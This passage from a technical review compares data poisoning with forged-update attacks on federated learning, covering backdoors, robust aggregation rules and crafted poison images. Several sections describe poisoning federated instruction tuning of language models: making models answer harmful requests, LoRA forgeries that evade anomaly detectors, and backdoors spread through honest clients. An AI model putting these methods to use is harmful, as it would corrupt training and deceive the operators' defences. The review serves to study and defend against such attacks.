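| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

By these numbers, forged updates did more damage on every dataset, even with a tenth as many attackers.

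The paper's results section contradicts this for FEMNIST. For the same shares of clients, it reports that poisoned data lowered accuracy by about 5 points and forged updates by about 2, while the introduction implies 2 and 10. The copy that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for the conference contains the same conflict. The paper also gives two different accuracies for Purchase without an attack, 85.4 per cent in the introduction and 81.2 in the appendix. The numbers may come from different runs, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy, so its FEMNIST results do not show which attack did more harm under plain averaging.

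The protective rules gave more consistent results. Norm bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean each kept the loss of accuracy to 1 point or less on all three datasets under every attack. When the researchers raised both attackers' shares to 1 per cent, most losses stayed below 1 point. In a 5,000-round test in which 0.1 per cent of clients forged updates, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points.

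This protection barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR10, norm bounding and trimmed mean matched the 86.6 per cent accuracy of plain averaging, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2 per cent. Norm bounding also needs much less computation than the other two. Data poisoning against norm bounding became effective only when the attacker had a large share of the clients, such as 10 per cent.

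### How measuring the best round hides damage

Shejwalkar and colleagues score an attack by taking the highest accuracy the global model reaches in any round without the attack and subtracting the highest it reaches under attack. If a model under attack learns well for 400 rounds and then collapses, the attack therefore gets the same score as if training had stopped at round 400.

This matters most for forged updates under plain averaging, where a single selected attacker "prevents any further learning", according to the paper. On FEMNIST, the server selects 50 clients per round. If 0.01 per cent of clients forge updates, about 0.5 per cent of rounds include a forger, or 2.5 rounds in 500. The chance that at least one of the 500 rounds includes a forger is about 92 per cent. In most runs, the final model would therefore be useless, even though the reported accuracy loss is only 2 or 10 points.

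The score also depends on when the first forger happens to appear. In half of all runs, one would appear by about round 139, but in 8 per cent of runs none would appear at all. Either of the paper's two figures for forged updates on FEMNIST could therefore be a genuine result from a single run. This timing does not explain the two figures for data poisoning, because a poisoned update does not ruin the model in one round.

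The measure suits an operator who tests the model after every round and keeps the best version. It is less suitable for a model that never stops training, such as one for a phone keyboard. The operator could restore an earlier copy after each collapse, but the server would select another forger about 200 rounds later on average.

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the measured damage could depend heavily on which round's model was evaluated. With the neural network for digits and the median rule, the final model had an error rate of 16 per cent after label flipping and 28 per cent after forged updates. When they instead kept the model with the lowest test error from any round, the error rates were 6 and 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent without an attack. Label flipping therefore appeared to do no damage by the second measure, and forging appeared to do much less. Under Krum, however,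 forged updates still produced an error rate of 69 per cent.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. In their tests on handwritten digits, 20 per cent of clients forged updates. They averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, so that a late collapse would lower the result. Accuracy fell by 81 points from 95 per cent under plain averaging, by 15 points under trimmed mean and by 12.5 points under Multi-Krum. But their share of forgers is 2,000 times the ceiling set by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The results are a reason for concern about small systems, but they do not refute a claim about systems with very few forgers.

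### Comparing the attackers at equal shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues let data poisoners control ten times as many clients as model poisoners. Their results therefore compare the threats they expect operators to face, not what each kind of attacker can do with one client.

On FEMNIST, 0.01 per cent of the clients is 3.4 clients, but on Purchase it is half a client and on CIFAR10 a tenth of a client. The paper does not say how the researchers simulated a fraction of a client. They may have made each selected client malicious with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that forgers would take part about 2.5 times over the 1,000 rounds on CIFAR10. If they instead used one whole client, it would take part about 25 times, and the forger's share would be 0.1 per cent, the same as the data poisoner's.

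The paper's tests with 1 per cent of clients compromised allow a fairer comparison. Under plain averaging, data poisoning had almost no effect on CIFAR10 or on a version of FEMNIST with 200 examples per client, even with poisoned datasets 100 times the normal size. Forged updates remained very damaging. This is expected, because 22 per cent of CIFAR10 rounds still include at least one forger, and a single forger is enough to do the damage.

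Under norm bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, neither attack lowered accuracy much when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. There may have been too few attackers of either kind to matter, so this result doesn't show that the two are equally strong. When Fang and colleagues gave each attacker 20 per cent of the clients, forged updates lowered accuracy far more than flipped labels did under most aggregation rules.

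### Limiting how much data a client can use

The strongest data attacks by Shejwalkar and colleagues used far more data than an honest client has. Each compromised client trained on 20,000 examples for FEMNIST and Purchase and 50,000 for CIFAR10, while an honest client held about 20 characters for FEMNIST and 50 photographs for CIFAR10. A compromised CIFAR10 client had as many images as all the honest clients combined. If 0.1 per cent of the 1,000 clients were compromised, the one compromised client would have to make about 1,000 noisy versions of each of its 50 photographs.

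The extra data gives the attacker many more training steps. On FEMNIST, clients make five passes over their data in batches of ten, so an honest client with 20 examples takes 10 steps, while a poisoner with 20,000 examples takes 10,000 steps. A cap of 100 times the normal dataset would limit the poisoner to 2,000 examples and 1,000 steps.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning does negligible damage when datasets are below this cap, even if 10 per cent of clients are compromised. They therefore recommend the cap as a simple defence. The operator can build it into the training code, which a data poisoner cannot change, but it does not stop a forger.

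How much a cap would help is uncertain, because the paper contradicts itself here too. Its section on dataset size describes the losses on FEMNIST as negligible even with 1,000 times the normal amount of data and up to 1 per cent of clients compromised. But another section attributes a loss of about 5 points to the attack with 20,000 examples, which is also 1,000 times the normal amount, with only 0.1 per cent compromised. A cap could be valuable if the loss was 5 points, but would prevent little damage if it was negligible. It takes little enough effort to be worth having in either case, provided it does not exclude honest clients with unusually large datasets.

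### The test on institutions

For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions that all took part in every round. The attackers were customers or patients, each of whom supplied 100 times as much data as an average user. They either spread the attackers evenly over the institutions or concentrated them in a few. Data poisoning had a negligible effect in both cases, even under plain averaging.

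This is a fairly demanding test of false records. If 0.1 per cent of users each supply 100 times the normal amount, about 9 per cent of all examples are poisoned. But when the attackers all belong to one institution, they can corrupt only one of the 50 updates.

The experiment therefore suggests that customers and patients can do little to lower accuracy. It did not include forged updates, so it does not show whether an institution would lower accuracy more by forging its update or by poisoning all its data.

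### A benchmark with both kinds of attack

Some recent studies of untargeted attacks leave out data poisoning. Shome and Eiers exclude compromised client data from their threat model, and Mouri and colleagues omit data poisoning because earlier work found it only minimally effective. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that designed Sentinel, make a broader comparison in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a benchmark that tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets. All clients take part in every round, and the attackers' share is one of the benchmark's general settings, so forgers do not appear to get a smaller share than data poisoners.

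Eight of the attacks forge updates to lower accuracy. Without an attack, the models' accuracy averaged 95.1 per cent on handwritten digits and 71.2 per cent on CIFAR10 across all the benchmark's settings. Seven of the eight attacks reduced accuracy on the digits by at least 28 points, the most damaging by 39. On CIFAR10, the losses ranged from 1 to 21 points. Label flipping reduced accuracy by 3.6 points on the digits and 1.1 on CIFAR10.

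These averages exaggerate the weakness of data poisoning, because the benchmark's label flipping is a targeted attack that replaces one chosen label with another. Even if it makes a model misclassify every image of one of the ten digits, overall accuracy falls by only about 10 points. The benchmark's other data attacks plant backdoors and are meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. The benchmark therefore has no data attack designed to lower accuracy as much as possible.

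The protective rules also did much worse than in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Against forged updates on the digits, accuracy averaged 78 per cent with norm bounding, 62 with plain averaging, 59 with trimmed mean and 57 with Multi-Krum. One likely reason is that every attacker took part in every round, while in a large cross-device system the server rarely selects one. Norm bounding compared well with more complicated rules, as Shejwalkar and colleagues had also found.

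Some forged updates did much more damage when clients held different data. One attack, Min-Max, moves its update as far as it can in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. When honest clients hold different data, their updates lie further apart, so the attacker can move the forged update further. In tests on the digits with one training step per round, Min-Max lowered accuracy by about 10 points when clients had similar data and 66 when their data differed. Targeted label flipping lowered it by about 2.5 points in both cases. On CIFAR10, the drop from Min-Max grew less, from about 8 to 13 points.

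Being able to send any update helps an attacker only if they choose an effective one. Zhang and colleagues found random noise to be among the most damaging attacks, lowering accuracy on CIFAR10 by an average of 21 points. Fang and colleagues had found random updates nearly harmless in most of their tests, but they drew those updates from the range of values that honest clients produced, so the updates looked much like honest ones and moved the model little.

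Mimic, one of the benchmark's forged-update attacks, copies an honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence and the other clients' data too little. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by 5.7 points, five times as much as label flipping did. A data poisoner who had a copy of that client's dataset could send nearly the same update by training on it honestly. The damage from label flipping is therefore a poor estimate of the most damage a data poisoner could do with updates produced by training.

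## How much weaker data poisoning is at planting backdoors

A data poisoner may come closer to matching a model poisoner at planting backdoors than in the untargeted experiments. A backdoor only has to change the model's output on a few inputs, which ordinary training on mislabelled examples does, whereas an attacker who wants to lower accuracy on every input has to undo what the model learns from honest clients in each round. If few honest clients hold inputs similar to the backdoored ones, few of their updates will counteract the backdoor.

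In the earlier logistic regression example with norm bounding, one round of poisoned data could raise the weight on an unfamiliar mark about 45 per cent as much as one forged update could. While the weight is still small, a data poisoner can therefore get the same increase by taking part in a little over twice as many rounds.

In a neural network, a backdoor can also disturb predictions for ordinary inputs, because all inputs share the same weights. *Attack of the Tails* shows why unusual inputs make better targets. Suppose the attacker wants to change one layer's output for a backdoor input while leaving its output for an ordinary input alone. Then

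change in weights ≥ required change in output / distance between the two inputs at that layer.

If the output has to change by 1 and the nearest ordinary input is 0.1 away, the weights must change by at least 10. If that input is 5 away, a change of 0.2 might be enough.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured a similar effect in word prediction. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", they needed an update of length 53 after scaling. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" cut the length to 27. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer ending "palatable" raised it to 90.

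### Targets that honest clients also hold

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* tested both data poisoning and model poisoning with a goal that conflicted strongly with the honest clients' data. Ten clients trained a network on 60,000 pictures of clothing and shoes, with all ten taking part in every round. One client was an attacker who wanted the global model to classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker, while the other nine held thousands of correctly labelled pictures of sandals.

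The model poisoner trained on a mislabelled picture of a sandal and multiplied the resulting update by ten to offset the averaging. The global model gave the wrong label a probability of 63 per cent in round 2, 93 per cent in round 3 and 99 per cent in round 4. The data poisoner did not control the code, so it could not scale its update. It added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to its training set and failed completely, with or without random noise on the copies.

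However, the data poisoner could have made its attack stronger by deleting its ordinary pictures and keeping only the mislabelled copies. These copies made up only about a seventh of its data, whereas the forged update came from training on the sandal alone. Deleting the ordinary pictures might help most when the server takes the median of each parameter. Under that rule, the model poisoner did not need to scale its update, and the global model gave the wrong label a probability of about 90 per cent in 11 of 14 rounds. Since a few training steps on one mislabelled picture produced this update, poisoned data might come close to reproducing it.

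Tolpegin et al. (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied attackers who control only data and relabel every image of one class as another. The experiments used 50 clients, with five selected per round, and ran for 200 rounds. The table shows the results on CIFAR10 when the attackers relabelled dogs as cats. Recall, the share of dogs that the model recognises, was about 69 per cent without an attack.

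| Share of clients that poison data | Loss of recall for dogs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 points |
| 4% | 3 points |
| 10% | 8 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 50 points |
| 40% | 69 points |

With 40 per cent of clients poisoned, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

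When the attackers left after round 75, the model recovered quickly and usually finished with about the same recall as a model that nobody had attacked. When they joined only after round 75, the result depended heavily on whether the last round included an attacker. Final recall for dogs averaged 57.5 per cent if it did and 73.1 per cent if it didn't. Honest clients hold many correctly labelled images of dogs, so a round without attackers repairs much of the damage.

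Relabelling a whole class affects common inputs, so it is not really a backdoor. The experiment also doesn't compare data poisoning with forged updates. It does show how strongly honest clients' data can counteract data poisoning that targets common inputs.

### How many more clients a data poisoner needs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared data poisoning and model poisoning on inputs that honest clients rarely or never have. In one task, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a chosen feature as birds. The feature was green paint, racing stripes, or a striped wall in the background, and only the attacker's clients had pictures with it. In the other, the attacker wanted a word predictor to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word.

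The table shows what share of the clients each attacker needed to reach similar mean backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds of plain averaging. In word prediction, that accuracy was 50 per cent. The model poisoner used model replacement, which scales up the malicious update so that it survives averaging.

| Task | Clients | Selected per round | Share needed with forged updates | Share needed with poisoned data |
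|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying cars as birds | 100 | 10 | 1% | 20% |
| Completing a sentence | 83,293 | 100 | 0.01% | 2.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a smaller gap for word prediction, where 8 forgers match 400 data poisoners among 80,000 clients. Data poisoning then needs 0.5 per cent of clients instead of 2.5 per cent. Forging therefore reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of 20 for images and either 50 or 250 for words, depending on which figure is used.

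In both tasks, the model poisoner multiplied its update by 100. The gaps between the two attackers are also roughly on the order of 100, so scaling alone could explain most of them. In 100 rounds of the word task, the server would select the model poisoner's clients about once and the data poisoner's clients 50 or 250 times. The data poisoner's many small updates had about the same effect as the model poisoner's one very large update.

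When one compromised client took part in just one round, a forged update immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100 per cent without affecting ordinary accuracy, while poisoned data failed to plant the backdoor. An attacker with one phone in a very large system therefore gains a great deal from forging updates if the server uses plain averaging.

The baseline may not have been data poisoning as defined here, because its clients may not have run the honest training code. Bagdasaryan and colleagues list special training settings for every client the attacker controls. In the word task, these clients made ten passes over their data instead of two, at a tenth of the honest clients' learning rate. If the baseline clients also used these settings, a true data poisoner might have done better or worse than they did.

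A rare trigger did not always help the data poisoner. In another test, the attacker wanted the model to classify any image with a particular pattern of pixels as a bird. Model replacement planted this backdoor, but data poisoning did not, even though honest clients had no images with the pattern. Data poisoning probably failed because the pattern has to override the contents of any image, whereas the green-car backdoor affects only one kind of car.

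### Better-chosen data

*Attack of the Tails* challenged the view that poisoned data was too weak to plant backdoors in federated learning. It used unusual inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that honest clients almost never hold, and it ran one attacker limited to data alongside two with control of the code:

- The data poisoner used the same training code and settings as honest clients.
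- The second attacker also trained on poisoned data but kept its local model within a fixed distance of the global one.
- The third attacker did the same, then scaled up the update to replace the global model.

In one task, 200 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, with ten selected per round. The attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, 1,948 clients trained a model to tell positive tweets from negative ones, also with ten selected per round. The attacker collected positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labelled them negative.

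Honest training on this data planted backdoors that persisted for a long time. *Attack of the Tails* reports that attackers needed only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the clients across all its tasks. It attributes the failure of earlier data poisoning partly to how the attacker mixed backdoor examples with ordinary ones. Including some ordinary examples helped the poisoned update look less unusual, but the attack was weak with too few backdoor examples. The attacks worked well when backdoor examples made up more than half of the attacker's data, compared with less than a third in the car experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

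The data poisoner may also have benefited from having a lot of data. It obtained 784 training images by rotating its photographs of planes, while the average honest client had 250. If it used them all, it took more training steps and received more weight in the average. Limiting each client's data would remove some of that advantage.

Honest clients could still weaken these backdoors if they held some of the unusual examples with correct labels. When they held half of these examples, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when they held 90 per cent. A company planning a backdoor about a rival's little-known product would therefore face less opposition than one targeting a famous brand.

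The shares of 0.5 to 1 per cent are still five to ten times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. But the share mostly determines how long the attack takes. Tests in *Attack of the Tails* went down to one attacker in every 100 rounds, which is 0.1 per cent of all updates when ten clients take part per round. The backdoor gradually appeared even at very low frequencies if training ran long enough. The paper does not identify which of its three attackers produced that result, so it is uncertain whether poisoned data alone would succeed at such low frequencies. Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that poisoned data does little harm concerns untargeted attacks, so it does not rule out backdoors.

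A later paper, *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), concluded that backdoors last longer when the attacker controls the code. In its tests on pictures of clothing with 100 clients, the effects of poisoned data faded quickly, while those of forged updates lasted longer. However, the data poisoners appear to have controlled 10 or 20 per cent of the clients and the model poisoners 50 per cent, which could explain much of the difference. The long-lasting backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* suggest that persistence depends at least as much on how often honest clients see similar inputs.

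### What norm bounding takes away

If scaling explains most of the forger's advantage, norm bounding should remove most of it. Sun and colleagues tested only forged updates, but their measurements allow a rough comparison. They trained a digit classifier with 3,383 clients and selected 30 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s in certain people's handwriting as 1s, and some honest clients held correctly labelled 7s in the same handwriting.

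Even without a defence, the attacker needed to take part often. The backdoor worked much less well when the attacker controlled 0.33 per cent of clients than when it controlled 3.3 per cent, an average of one attacker-controlled client per round. The attack also became harder when it targeted more people's handwriting, because the model had more to learn and honest clients had more examples to correct it with.

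The threshold of 3 that stopped this backdoor would not shorten a data poisoner's update of length 2, which is near the top of the honest range. It would limit a forged update to 1.5 times that length, compared with 30 or more times without the threshold. The forger could still choose a better direction for the update. Sun and colleagues did not test whether poisoned data could plant the same backdoor, but if a scaled forgery fails at this threshold, a data poisoner would probably fail too.

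The protection depends on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found that a threshold of 5 with a little added noise lowered backdoor accuracy to 16 per cent, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. On Reddit comments, a threshold of 10 still left three backdoors with accuracies of about 60 to 70 per cent.

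Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found word prediction hard to protect. In rounds of 1,000 clients, forged updates still worked against norm bounding with added noise if at least 50 clients (5 per cent) were attackers, whereas one was enough under plain averaging. Settings strict enough to stop the attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task.

### Getting past robust aggregation

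Controlling the code also helps an attacker when the server rejects unusual updates. A model poisoner can limit how far its model moves during training, but a data poisoner has to accept whatever update the honest code produces. *Attack of the Tails* tested this difference under several server rules, with one attacker taking part every ten rounds. The table shows which backdoors succeeded. RFA, proposed by Pillutla and colleagues, uses the geometric median, a point with the smallest total distance from all the updates.

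| Defence | Poisoned data, planes | Poisoned data, tweets | Forged updates, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| RFA | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Multi-Krum | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Krum | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

Norm bounding and RFA slowed the data poisoner, but it still planted the backdoor by participating repeatedly. On images, Krum and Multi-Krum rejected most of its updates because training on the poisoned data moved the model too far. The forger avoided rejection by letting its model move only a short distance, which it reduced as training went on.

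Krum can help an attacker whose update it chooses. It uses only one update, which reaches the global model at full strength, so the attacker doesn't need to scale it up. *Attack of the Tails* found that this strengthened the forger's attack. In the clothing experiment, Krum chose the forged update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the attacker had multiplied the backdoor part of that update by only two.

Krum worked against poisoned data, but it also excluded honest clients, because both Krum and Multi-Krum rejected unfamiliar data whether or not its labels were correct. When *Attack of the Tails* gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of these clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

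These results do not rule out a poisoned image dataset that could pass Krum. *Attack of the Tails* suggests that an attacker might hide the update better by altering the examples, but does not test this. *Partner in Crime* (2024) later developed a way to prepare mislabelled data that strengthens both data poisoning and model poisoning. It reports that the improved attacks remained hard to detect under Krum, the median and Flame, a more recent defence. Older experiments with simple mislabelling may therefore understate what a data poisoner can do to a chosen target.

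### Harmful data in language-model tuning

Newer experiments apply these attacks to language models. In instruction tuning, developers train a language model on requests paired with suitable answers. Federated instruction tuning lets several organisations do this together without sharing their examples. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that train on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. These clients follow the standard training procedure, so the attack is pure data poisoning.

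The attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones normally. This resembles a backdoor because it affects only some inputs, but it needs no special trigger. Ye and colleagues evaluated the attack with four training datasets and three safety tests. It lowered the model's safety score by as much as 70 per cent, and six existing federated defences improved the score by at most 4 percentage points.

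According to Ye and colleagues, these defences fail because malicious updates resemble honest ones. Honest clients teach the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful requests in the same way, so there is little for a rule that looks for unusual updates to detect. In the experiment with pictures of planes, by contrast, the poisoned data produced an unusually large update.

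Poisoned data already passed the defences, so forging updates could have done little to help this attack pass them. Forging might still have let the attacker use fewer clients or rounds, but Ye and colleagues tested only data poisoning.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without controlling any client. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues spread poisoned examples across honest clients in federated instruction tuning. With less than 10 per cent of the training data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Existing federated defences missed the attack because they look for malicious clients, and these clients were honest. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses the same threat by looking for poisoned examples in the clients' data.

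If many organisations collected text from the same public source, an attacker who contaminated that source could poison the data of clients outside its control. Data poisoning would then reach more clients than model poisoning, because an attacker can forge updates only from clients whose code it controls. A comparison that gives both attackers the same number of clients leaves out this advantage.

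Many federated systems use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original language model fixed and trains two small matrices whose product changes its behaviour. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a client can forge an update by sending two matrices that each look normal but have a harmful product. The attack needed no training data, worked on several language models, and evaded standard anomaly detectors.

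Poisoned data also evaded the defences in Ye and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear how much this kind of forgery adds. The two attacks had different aims and faced different detectors, so measuring the gap would require giving both attackers the same target, number of clients and defences. In October 2026, *FedGraph* still described the effects of backdoor attacks on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

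## Whether crafted data can imitate forged updates in neural networks

The equivalence that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for convex models does not extend to neural networks, and most experiments so far compare carefully designed updates with simple mislabelling. Bouaziz and colleagues instead tested how closely crafted images could reproduce the effect of a forged gradient in a neural network. The attacker who crafts images and the one who forges gradients both read the model's parameters and revise the attack at every step, so they differ only in that the first must work through data.

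Both attackers also know how the server combines gradients and updates the model. They cannot see the honest images in the current batch, so they estimate the honest gradients from a separate set of similar images. At every step they add their own gradients or images, which make up 1 to 48 per cent of the batch.

### Searching for images with a harmful gradient

The data poisoner uses gradient inversion, a technique from privacy attacks in which someone who has seen a client's gradient tries to recover the private image that produced it. They start with an arbitrary image, compute its gradient, and adjust the pixels until that gradient resembles the one they saw. Bouaziz and colleagues run the same search but aim for a gradient that an attacker made up.

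They tried three harmful gradients. If g is the average honest gradient, p is the average gradient of the poisoned images and α is the poisoned share of the batch, then the average gradient of the whole batch is (1 − α)g + αp. The cosine in the table is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

| Attack | Aim | What the search for images minimises |
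|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Make the batch average point against g, so that training runs backwards | The cosine between the batch average and g |
| Orthogonal gradient | Put the batch average at right angles to g, so that training stalls | The square of that cosine |
| Little is Enough | Make p equal to g − zσ, where σ is the spread of the honest gradients in each parameter | The squared distance between p and g − zσ |

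In the last attack, the attacker picks the number z that moves the server's result furthest. After each adjustment, the search clips the pixels back into the permitted range.

There may be no crafted data whose gradient exactly matches the forged update. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the network in the main experiments has 1.6 million parameters, each with its own gradient entry. The attacker would need about 520 images to have as many numbers to adjust as entries to match, and even then the limits on pixel values could rule out a solution. In a privacy attack, by contrast, a solution must exist because a real image produced the gradient.

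The required length is another obstacle. To reverse the batch average, p must point against g and be more than (1 − α)/α times as long. That is 99 times as long when 1 per cent of the batch is malicious, and 4 times when 20 per cent is. A forger can submit a gradient of that length directly, but a data poisoner has to find images that produce it.

But the attacker may not need to match a forged update closely. In a small preliminary test, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a network to tell whether exactly one of two numbers was above 0.5. They then added copies of a single mislabelled point until it made up 10 per cent of the data. When they used the most damaging point, one more training step reduced accuracy almost to chance. One step was not enough to do this when the copies made up only 0.5 per cent of the data.

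### What the crafted images achieved

In the main experiments, the researchers trained a network to sort CIFAR10 photographs into ten classes, running each setting four times. With plain averaging and 1 per cent of the batch malicious, all three forged gradients held the model's best accuracy at about 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

The crafted images were less reliable. The researchers first updated the model by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters against the average gradient by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. At 1 per cent, the images for Little is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, although every poisoned image was valid. The images for the other two attacks at most slowed training slightly.

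The difference may come from how each attack sets its target. Under plain averaging, a larger z always moves the average further, so the formula for Little is Enough sets no upper limit on z. A search that aims at a very distant gradient will favour images with large gradients, which can make SGD diverge. The other two searches depend only on the direction of the batch average.

The data attack failed to ruin the model when the researchers replaced SGD with Adam, an update rule that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. At 1 per cent, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1 per cent to between 66.3 and 66.4. Forged gradients still reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, probably because they were long enough to determine both the direction and the length of the average.

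Larger amounts of poison mostly slowed training under Adam. When attackers poisoned 20 per cent of the batch, the best accuracy was still between 61 and 63 per cent, but the model took 17 to 34 passes over the data to reach it instead of 4. Bouaziz and colleagues count such delays as an attack because training a large model is expensive.

They also tested Multi-Krum, set to tolerate up to 10 per cent of the gradients being malicious. The table shows how often it accepted gradients computed from crafted images.

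| Attack with crafted images | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Orthogonal gradient | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| Little is Enough | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

Little is Enough was designed to get past rules of this kind, and the crafted images could do so too. With 5 per cent of the batch poisoned, they sharply reduced the model's accuracy. But getting past the rule did not always damage the model, and Multi-Krum made it more robust overall. The forged version of the attack cut the best accuracy to 42 per cent at 1 per cent contamination and to 15 per cent at 5 per cent.

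The results also depended on the network, so an attacker could not rely on one method for every model. Bouaziz and colleagues used Adam to train a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, and repeated the attacks on it. The crafted images were less successful and had to make up a larger share of the batch. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal gradient eventually reduced the transformer to guessing, whereas Little is Enough only slowed its training.

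### Tighter limits on the images

Bouaziz and colleagues compared three limits on the attacker's images under SGD. The loosest allowed any numbers as pixel values, the next only whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the strictest only images very close to a real photograph. The attack weakened with each tighter limit.

It is unclear how strict the limit on the last set was. The paper limits the total difference from a real photograph, summed over all 3,072 values, to 32/255. If values run from 0 to 1, that allows a total change of only 32 brightness levels across the whole image. If the limit applied to each value separately, as is common in this kind of research, the changes could be visible.

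Early stopping, which here means keeping the version of the model that scored best on validation images, also limited the damage but did not remove it. The harm from Little is Enough at 1 per cent was still significant in the best version of each model. Early stopping cannot help against the forged gradients under plain averaging, because no version of those models was any good.

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that crafted data can do as much damage as forged gradients, but succeeds less often. Their experiments are good evidence that valid data can ruin a neural network, but they do not show that the two kinds of attacker are equally strong.

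### Changing nothing but labels

When the server uses robust aggregation, an attacker who can change only labels may still do nearly as much harm as one who forges updates. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who reads the model at every step and then relabels some of the examples it controls. The attacker calculates how far relabeling each example would turn the batch's gradient away from the honest one, and changes the labels with the largest effect. For logistic regression under plain averaging, this is provably the best choice at each step, though not necessarily over a whole training run.

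On small two-layer networks, the method did more damage than random relabelling. Under the median and trimmed mean, its effect approached that of a forged version of Little is Enough. These rules stop a forger from gaining by sending extreme values, while relabelled real images produce gradients that look ordinary. In the tests with normalised images, the attacker's gradients were on average at most 3 per cent longer than honest ones, so norm bounding would hardly affect them.

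The comparison favours the data poisoner in two ways. First, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi match the share of labels changed to the share of clients that forge gradients, so they compare an attacker who controls 40 per cent of the data and relabels half of it with a forger who controls 20 per cent of the clients. They also found that choosing from a larger pool of examples often did more damage than changing more labels in a small one. Second, their forger always shifted its gradient by three standard deviations, while the forger in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues adjusted the shift to the server's rule.

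Even so, the result suggests that part of the large gap Fang and colleagues measured arose because their data poisoner chose labels by a fixed rule.

### From one gradient to a client's update

Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now because the attacker must read the parameters and replace the data at every step. A federated client usually takes many steps per round, so the attacker would have to follow the local model as it changes and swap the data between steps. Anyone who can interfere with a running program that much can probably alter the update too. Shejwalkar and colleagues gave a similar reason for dismissing white-box data poisoners.

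The hospital analyst mentioned earlier, who can read the model and edit records, is a more plausible attacker. The analyst could craft images for the global model before the code runs, but those images would suit only the first training step. If the client takes ten steps, the model will already have changed before each of the other nine. The analyst would need a single dataset that produces the harmful update over all ten steps, and might not know the order in which the code will use the examples.

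Planning ahead like this is possible but takes a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier method that optimises images by simulating a few training steps, needs the equivalent of 8,893 passes over the training data. Much of that computation came from using 24 models so that the poison would work on an unfamiliar network. An attacker who can read the current model would not need to do this.

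More local steps also have an advantage for the data poisoner, since they allow a longer update. It is therefore an open question whether they make a forged update easier or harder to imitate. The experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues most closely match a system in which each client takes one step per round and sends the resulting gradient.

The contamination levels also depend on the attacker being present at every step, which is plausible in cross-silo training but not in training a phone keyboard model. Bouaziz and colleagues defend the higher levels by citing estimates that bots make up 5 to 15 per cent of Twitter's users. Those bots can supply data but cannot read a model's parameters and respond to each step of its training.

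El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that employees of data providers, or attackers who compromise labelling tools, could change only the labels. They suggest that such an attacker who cannot read the model could train a substitute on whatever data the attacker controls and use it to choose the labels, but they expect this to work less well.

### Poisons prepared once in advance

Most data poisoners would have to prepare their data before training and could not change it afterwards. *Witches' Brew* showed in 2020 that this can be enough to change a model's answer for one image. Suppose the attacker wants a future model to label a particular photograph of an otter as a dog. Training on the otter with the wrong label would produce a gradient that teaches this mistake. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled photographs of dogs until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction.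 Ordinary training on these photographs then also teaches the model to label the otter as a dog.

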